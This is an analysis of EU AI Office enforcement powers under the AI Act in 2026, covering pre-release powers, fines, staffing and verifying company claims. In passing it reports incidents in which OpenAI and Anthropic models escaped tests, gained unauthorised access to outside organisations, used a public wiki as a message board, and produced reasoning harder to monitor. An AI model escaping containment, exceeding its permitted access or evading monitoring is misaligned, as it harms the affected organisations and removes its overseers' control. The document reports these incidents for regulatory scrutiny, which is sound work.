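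A separate set of draft rules covers the AI Office's new powers over AI systems and does not apply to proceedings about models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on these draft rules.

### Can the Commission act before a release?

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Articles 91 to 93 do not explicitly grant or exclude this power.

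The main argument against using these powers before a model is released is that the Commission can use them only against providers. Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, a company that has not released its model could argue that it is not yet a provider. But Article 52 already uses the word for companies that have yet to release a model.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that providers' obligations apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". If providers have obligations before release, the Commission should be able to ask whether they are meeting them. The definition of systemic risk also includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so the AI Office can investigate a risk before anyone has used the model.

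Restriction is harder to apply before a release. "Making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, according to the definition shown in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A release is the first such supply, so a request to restrict supply could literally cover it. But Article 93 lists restriction beside withdrawal and recall, which both imply that the model is already available. The MEP Brando Benifei also spoke to Soares about restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market".

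| Power | Main condition | Usable before an EU release? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Needed to assess compliance | Probably, if the company plans to release the model in the EU |
| Evaluation | Insufficient answers, or an investigation of systemic risk | Probably, on the same condition |
| Mitigation | Serious concern after an evaluation | Probably, on the same condition |
| Restriction | Necessary and appropriate | Disputed |
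| Withdrawal or recall | Necessary and appropriate | No |
| Interim order | Urgency and an apparent infringement | Yes by its wording, but open to challenge |
| Fine | Intentional or negligent infringement | Yes, for duties that arise earlier, such as notification |

The interim order is the strongest of these tools for delaying a launch. If a company announced that it would release a systemic-risk model in three days and had not assessed whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission could order the company to wait, but would have to argue that it was already in breach of Article 55.

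The company would have good grounds to challenge such an order. The procedural regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself an essential power that the Act does not contain. The Commission could reply that an interim order is only a temporary form of the restriction in Article 93. No court has ruled on this question.

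Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the research exemption places testing outside the Act.

Stan's claim is therefore probably right for models that a company intends to release in the EU, but it is easy to misread. The Commission does not have to evaluate a model before release, and the provider does not have to wait to find out whether it will. Release is lawful unless the Commission intervenes, so even an interim order is a power to stop a release.

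### What a missed deadline can cost

A late notification infringes Article 52, so the maximum fine is the same whether or not a company has signed the Code. The fine for a delay of a few weeks should be much lower than the maximum, since the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Commission has not yet fined anyone, so there is no precedent for the amount.

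A missing Model Report breaches only the Code, and Article 101 allows fines only for infringing the Act.

| Failure | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Notification sent late | Fine up to the maximum | Fine up to the maximum |
| No Model Report by the release | Breach of the Code, with a fine only if the Commission also proves a breach of the Act | No duty to submit one |
| No reply to a formal request for the same evidence | Fine up to the maximum | Fine up to the maximum |
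| No adequate assessment of systemic risk | Fine up to the maximum | Fine up to the maximum |

A signatory that fails to submit its report can no longer use the Code to prove that it complies with Article 55 for that model, and it will find it harder to argue that its commitments should reduce a fine. The AI Office can also make the voluntary duty enforceable by requesting the report's contents under Article 91. The company must then hand over any evidence it has, and its answer may prove the breach if it never did the risk assessment.

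If the AI Office asks Meta, which has not signed the Code, how it tested a model, Meta can be punished for refusing to answer in the same way as OpenAI, which has signed. The Code therefore affects when the Office gets the information more than what it can eventually get.

### The record from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company can't be fined for leaving a "simple" request unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception, so a provider that ignores a request could be fined despite the title.

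Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

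| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The enforcement powers begin to apply |
| 10 August | The procedural rules enter into force |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 11 September | Regnier mentions recalls in connection with the OpenAI incidents |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
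| 14 October | Euronews reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | The Commission asks both companies for more details |

The September incident report concerned OpenAI agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier refused to say when the Commission had received the report. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Regnier said a report was not "just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

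An earlier incident is a clearer candidate for a penalty. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and reached RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to Soares, Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish an omission from before August because it had no power to impose fines then, but the Commission could reply that the omission continued after it gained that power. The Commission has not announced any proceedings.

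By October the Commission was focusing on the two companies whose models had broken out of tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation into agents that hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

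The formal requests may also have been a step towards an evaluation. If the formal answers prove inadequate too, the AI Office can cite their gaps to justify a compliance evaluation. It could not rely on gaps in documents that a company volunteered, because these are not information "gathered pursuant to Article 91". The AI Office now has the option of evaluating the models, but this does not mean that it plans to do so.

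Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the panel met that day to discuss recent losses of control.

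The November questions were more specific. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news service Rapporteur. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

No formal evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 appears to be public as of early December. The tests that ENISA negotiated with companies do not count as formal evaluations. The AI Office may have started an evaluation confidentially, since the Act does not require it to announce one.

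Four months without a fine is not unusual for EU enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took about two years from opening proceedings against X to issuing its first fine. But a company can release several new models in two years, so an investigation at that pace might end after the model is off the market.

### Staff and informants

The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the responsible unit had 36 people in late July. The two numbers may count slightly different groups, but both are well below the 100 that the chairs of the Code had called for. The first round of requests covered more than 30 providers,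 so the unit had about one person per provider.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts from the scientific panel, without an open call, to carry out evaluations. In July the AI Office named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

Three new channels let outsiders report problems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains:

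- People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models can use the whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build on someone else's model can report that model's provider through a separate channel.
- Anyone can use the complaint tool, but only about providers of AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises.

The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of the three for enforcing the duties on systemic-risk models. An employee may know that a company notified late, rewrote its risk tiers before a launch or never finished its tests. Customers that build on the model would rarely see any of this, and the public never would.

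The European AI Office has also invited people to register for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, where they can see how staff choose and run the tests. This is hard to reconstruct from a finished report. The Hungarian government has proposed something similar, with EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The workshop is only preparation, and the AI Office has not announced placing evaluators in any company.

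### Has any release waited for Brussels?

There is no public case of a company delaying a model because the AI Office had not responded to a notification or a Model Report. Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, but they have given other reasons.

| Product or model | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Reached the EU in July, two months after most other countries | Questions from the Irish data protection authority |
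| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones in the EU about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Meta did not license them to users in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment in Europe |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Foreign users lost access | A US order on national-security grounds |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pre-training delayed by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

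The first three cases show that European law can delay a launch, but all three happened before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. They mostly involved laws on personal data and dominant platforms. Meta's complaint was broader and may have included the AI Act, but Meta chose to withhold those models without an order from the Commission.

The Commission caused neither of Anthropic's two delays in 2026. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it would not start pre-training its next model until January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Both delays apply worldwide, but the training delay affects releases only later.

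The Code requires something similar when a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, so a company can pause either voluntarily or because of a legal duty. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the training delay and said that no incident had prompted it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the Code contributed to the delay without the company's internal documents.

Releases continued after the enforcement powers began. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to verified organisations on 1 September, eight days after the first information requests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access before that release. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, although it reported in the system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

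The public evidence is limited because the AI Office holds its technical dialogues in private, and a company that delayed a launch by two weeks to answer the Office's questions would have little reason to say so. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has also declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available in the EU. Short delays may therefore have happened without becoming public, but a long delay to a leading model would have been hard to hide from customers.

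### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

The most common criticism is that the system depends on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter to the European Council in November, The Future Society and two other civil society groups argued that the most demanding obligations rest on "self-declarations", as Uuk reports. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to develop ways to verify companies' claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results.

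The criticism is well founded for compute, since outsiders cannot verify a figure close to the threshold. The AI Office would need to request training logs and hardware records, and have staff who can spot inconsistencies in them.

Evaluation results are easier to check, because the AI Office can repeat a test. It can demand the weights and employee-level access, which is more than most independent evaluators get. But it would need enough staff to use that access, and it cannot repeat every test for every model, so random checks would be more realistic. A company that doesn't know which tests the Office will repeat has a reason to report all its results accurately.

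Incidents are the hardest to verify. In November, for example, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been. The Commission can fine a company for a false answer, but only if it finds out that the answer was false. This is another reason to have the whistleblower tool and evaluators inside companies.

Martino Lena makes a different objection, that companies present value judgements as technical findings. Better access alone would not answer it. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the dangerous task but would not. This errs towards overstating the danger. She accepts that the choice is defensible, but the system card does not present it as a choice that another company might make differently.

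Her remedy is for the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make such judgements. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why, so the Office could compare companies and question the outliers. This would not set a minimum standard, so a company could explain a weak choice clearly and still keep it. But comparing companies is a sensible first step towards common limits.

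Others worry that the Commission will not go beyond asking questions. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the information requests "a necessary first step" but not enough. The open letter asks the Commission to follow them with its other powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Benifei thinks the law is strong enough, but that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

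Providers may also be able to get around a restriction or recall. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the model in question and was now using a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as disconnecting a model from the internet until its provider has fixed a safety problem. The Commission could ask for such a disconnection under Article 93 after an evaluation, and could write the condition to cover later versions from the same pre-training run.

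The Commission denies that it lacks the means to act. A spokesperson said in September that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report, says the EU insists the Act is powerful enough because it carries the threat of fines or even bans. The Commission has been slow to escalate, and calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice".

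That approach makes sense when a company is cooperative and the problem is unclear. It is less convincing for a failure to report an incident, where the facts are simple and a modest fine would show other companies that the deadline matters. A quick decision on the RubyGems case would also test whether the Commission can punish omissions from before August 2026.

Industry leaders have accepted some of the critics' points. Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed his call to slow AI development. Such promises could make the AI Office's work easier, but companies can withdraw them. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic made its commitment only days after releasing Mythos 5.1 without the British institute's tests.
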